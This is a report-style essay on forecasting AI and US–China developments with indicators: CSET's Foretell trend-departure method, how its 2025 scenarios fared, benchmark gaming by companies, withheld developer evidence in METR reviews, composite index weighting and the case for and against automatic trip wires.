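An analyst who tracked the two indicators with the highest individual scores, chip sales and electricity use, would learn no more than from chip sales alone. The third indicator has the lowest individual score but is the best addition to chip sales. An analyst should therefore choose the first indicator by its own score and each later one by how much it adds to those already chosen.

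Electricity use could still serve as a check on chip sales figures. The example assumes that the forecaster knows chip sales exactly, but real figures contain errors. *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators* (Zarnowitz, 1992) notes that using related series reduces the risk of being misled if their errors are independent, but that counting one variable several times gives it too much weight. Analysts can use electricity data to correct an estimate of chip sales without treating the data as separate evidence about the outcome.

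### The Foretell method

An analyst also needs a way to tell whether an indicator has moved enough to matter. CSET's Foretell project, which began in 2020, compared each indicator with its own past. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe five steps:

1. Start with scenarios for the world three to seven years ahead, and break each one down into predictors, the nearer-term trends that would lead to it.
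2. Choose one or more measurable quantities, called metrics, for each predictor.
3. Collect each metric's past values, and ask a crowd to forecast its future ones. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students.
4. Project the past values forward with a standard statistical method, and measure the gap between this projection and the crowd's forecast.
5. Divide each gap by the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval, then average the results for each predictor.

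The trend departure is the gap between an indicator's value and its projection, divided by the width of the projection's interval. It puts trade, visas and opinion polls on one scale, and it also works for values that are already known. In 2019, goods trade between the United States and China was worth $560 billion, $109 billion below the projection. The interval was $71 billion wide, so the trend departure was 109/71, or 1.5.

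For 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. That gap is larger than the one for 2019, but the trend departure is only 0.9 because the history now included the unusual 2019 figure, which widened the interval to $156 billion. A lasting change therefore stands out less each year. Analysts who use this measure over decades should also compare new values with the original projection.

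The method also works poorly for the slowest variables. ASML has had 100 percent of the market for EUV lithography machines every year since chipmakers began using them commercially. A projection based on that record would have an interval of zero width, so calculating the trend departure would require dividing by zero. For variables like this, an analyst has to decide in advance which event counts as a change, such as a chipmaker using a rival's machine in production.

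### What the crowd expected for 2025

*Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, June 2020) described the scenarios that Foretell used. In "Domestic & Securitized", US-China tensions rise, the economy stays weak and AI depends more on defence money. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease, and AI companies thrive and hire remote workers around the world. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions and the AI industry both grow. Aiken and Page left out a fourth world with low tensions and a declining AI industry. The table shows the crowd's forecasts in October 2020 and what each scenario required.

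| Predictor | Forecast trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | +0.6 | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| Defence investment in AI research | +0.2 | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| Commercial investment in AI research | +0.2 | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | Fall | Rise | Not used |
| Remote tech work | +5.2 | No rise | Rise | Not used |

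The tensions score is the average of four metrics: falling trade (0.9), fewer visas for highly skilled Chinese workers (1.1), worse American opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace (0). Page and colleagues show that giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would raise the score from 0.6 to 0.8. They conclude that the two scenarios with rising tensions are the most likely, and that commercial investment slightly favours Tense Balance.

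### How the forecasts turned out

The Tense Balance scenario was broadly right. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips from 2022, and in 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. The scenario also predicted that balancing economic and security interests would become a defining political issue. The US government's reversals in 2025 over Nvidia's sales to China fit that prediction well.

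Other details were wrong. Aiken and Page expected the boom to come from healthcare screening, driverless cars and factory robots, which people would have got used to during the pandemic. They didn't mention chatbots or coding agents. They also expected the defence department and the technology industry to be deeply divided, but in July 2025 the department awarded four leading AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each.

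This success is weak evidence for the method. Picking two of three scenarios at random would include the right one two thirds of the time. Commercial investment, the predictor that separated the two favourites, had a departure of only 0.2. When CSET later scored the forecasts, it treated anything below 0.3 as no departure.

CSET scored the first 16 metrics with known results. The crowd's average error was 0.34, compared with about 0.56 for the projections. The crowd beat the projection on eight metrics, did worse on three and roughly tied on five. For trade in 2020, it forecast a departure of −0.8, and the actual figure was −0.5. But the crowd expected defence spending on AI to be well above the projection, and spending came in below it. That removed one of the two predictors that had favoured the leading scenarios. CSET also warns that the sample was small and that some questions stayed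 open during the period people were forecasting.

Trade was a worse indicator after that. In 2021 it was about $657 billion, close to the projection of $647 billion and far above the crowd's forecast of $505 billion. Replacing the crowd's forecast with the actual figure reduces the tensions score from 0.6 to 0.4. Trade then reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022, the year the chip controls began, and fell to roughly $415 billion in 2025. American demand for goods affects trade as much as politics does, so trade was high for two years despite the tensions it was supposed to measure, and even a perfect forecast of trade would have misled anyone who used it to forecast tensions.

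### Changed definitions

Moore and Shiskin recognised that improving a series often makes it harder to compare with its own past. They deducted points for breaks in a series, but comparability could change the final score by at most two points out of 100. Comparability deserves far more weight in a set of indicators meant to last decades.

AI capability measures have needed frequent changes. Most tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones (METR, 2026). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and also getting harder to measure. Their new tasks are longer, and some are open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's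 staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon based on tasks that a computer can check therefore omits some of the abilities that matter most for automating research, but human judges are slower and may disagree.

The definitions and coverage of structural indicators change, as the growth of Epoch AI's data-centre database showed, even though the indicators don't saturate as benchmarks do. The usual remedy is to publish the old and new versions side by side for several years. If the new version is always about 20 percent higher, an analyst can rescale the old one and join the two into one series. If the percentage gap keeps changing, the versions measure different things and should stay separate.

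### Withheld data

A series can also break because a company stops sharing the evidence behind it. For a pilot study in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to information about the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. By contrast, Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence behind METR's November assessment, in redactions it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

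METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but a later researcher can't use this to recalculate the result with a better method. Anthropic's reason suggests the problem will get worse, since the evidence that best explains fast progress is also the most useful to competitors. Chip ownership and factory locations are easier to track in this respect, because outsiders can estimate them without a developer's cooperation.

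The evidence companies publish may be weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

### Gaming

Goodhart's law applies to any measure that affects policy or reputation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives examples from benchmarks. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a public leaderboard, but released a substantially different version. OpenAI funded a difficult mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them did not know about this arrangement.

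Some structural indicators are easier to game than others. A company can't fake a working chip factory, but it can move its chips into a joint venture and reduce its ownership share without giving up control. A government could guard against this by also tracking who uses the chips, and by leaving at least one related measure out of any rule so that nobody has a reason to distort it.

Forecasts can also make a variable more stable. Sarma and colleagues recount how Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target for the chip industry. Companies expected their competitors to keep pace with it, so they invested enough to do the same. Growth in training compute may persist partly for the same reason. If so, a loss of confidence among investors could end a trend that had looked like a technical regularity.

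### Weights in a composite index

Zarnowitz gives good reasons for combining indicators into one index. Different causes dominate in different recessions, so no single series works every time, and averaging cancels some of the noise. But an average can hide disagreement between its components.

The Conference Board, a business research group, combines ten series into a Leading Economic Index for the United States. In *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022), it projected a recession starting around the end of 2022 or early 2023, but none came. A year later, in *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December*, it still warned of a recession, although six of the ten components had made positive contributions that month. By February 2024 the Board no longer expected a recession that year, according to RISMedia's *Leading Index* (2024).

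The investment research firm NDR blamed the choice of the index's components. According to Business Insider, NDR found that five of the ten measured goods and only one measured services, which make up roughly 85 percent of the economy. When spending moved from goods to services, the five goods series fell together, so the index included the same shift five times.

Averaging the Foretell predictors would have produced a similar error. With equal weights, and signs reversed where a scenario required a fall, Virtually Integrated scores 0.86, Tense Balance 0.33 and Domestic & Securitized −0.86. Remote job advertisements alone would have put Virtually Integrated first, even though three of its five predictors pointed the other way. Page and colleagues chose not to average across predictors because they had too few metrics for a reliable average. An AI index would also mix risks that can move in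 opposite directions. Analysts should publish the separate indicators, and if they also publish an average, they should report how many components point the other way.

### Trip wires and continuing assessment

A trip wire is a threshold that automatically triggers a response chosen in advance. Sarma and colleagues advise against using AI indicators this way. They argue that the right threshold is hard to choose beforehand, that people will dispute what crossing it means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues instead value indicators for structuring continuing assessment and giving people a shared vocabulary.

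The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Policy may have stayed the same because nobody had committed in advance to act when AI passed those milestones. Without a commitment, officials can explain away each new reading, and companies that would lose from a response have time to lobby against it. Committing early is also most useful for the changes that Barnett rates as hard to undo, because the chance to act could pass during a long debate.

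Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research illustrates both arguments. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The measurement was too imprecise to settle this, as Sarma and colleagues would expect. But because Anthropic had committed to a number, METR could challenge a specific claim instead of a general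 assurance.

False alarms are another reason not to make every response automatic. Suppose a government tracks ten indicators, and measurement error gives each a 5 percent chance of falsely crossing its threshold in any year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Requiring two crossings in a row reduces the chance for each indicator to 0.25 percent in any given pair of years, but it delays every real alarm by a year. That delay is acceptable for a gradual shift in market shares but dangerous when chips are disappearing from known sites. The rule also fails if the same flawed source causes the error both times.

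The two positions are closer than they look, because Sarma and colleagues also want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Once AI crossed such a threshold, officials would have to revise their plans, but they would still decide what the new plans should be. A government could make a trigger harder to ignore by naming in advance who carries out the review, which data they can demand and when they must publish their conclusions.

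Some laws already work this way. In California and the EU, a developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on extra duties without further debate. These are mostly duties to document and report risks, so a false alarm does little harm. An automatic shutdown of data centres would need much better evidence, because a mistake would be expensive and companies would have a strong reason to dispute or manipulate the measurement.
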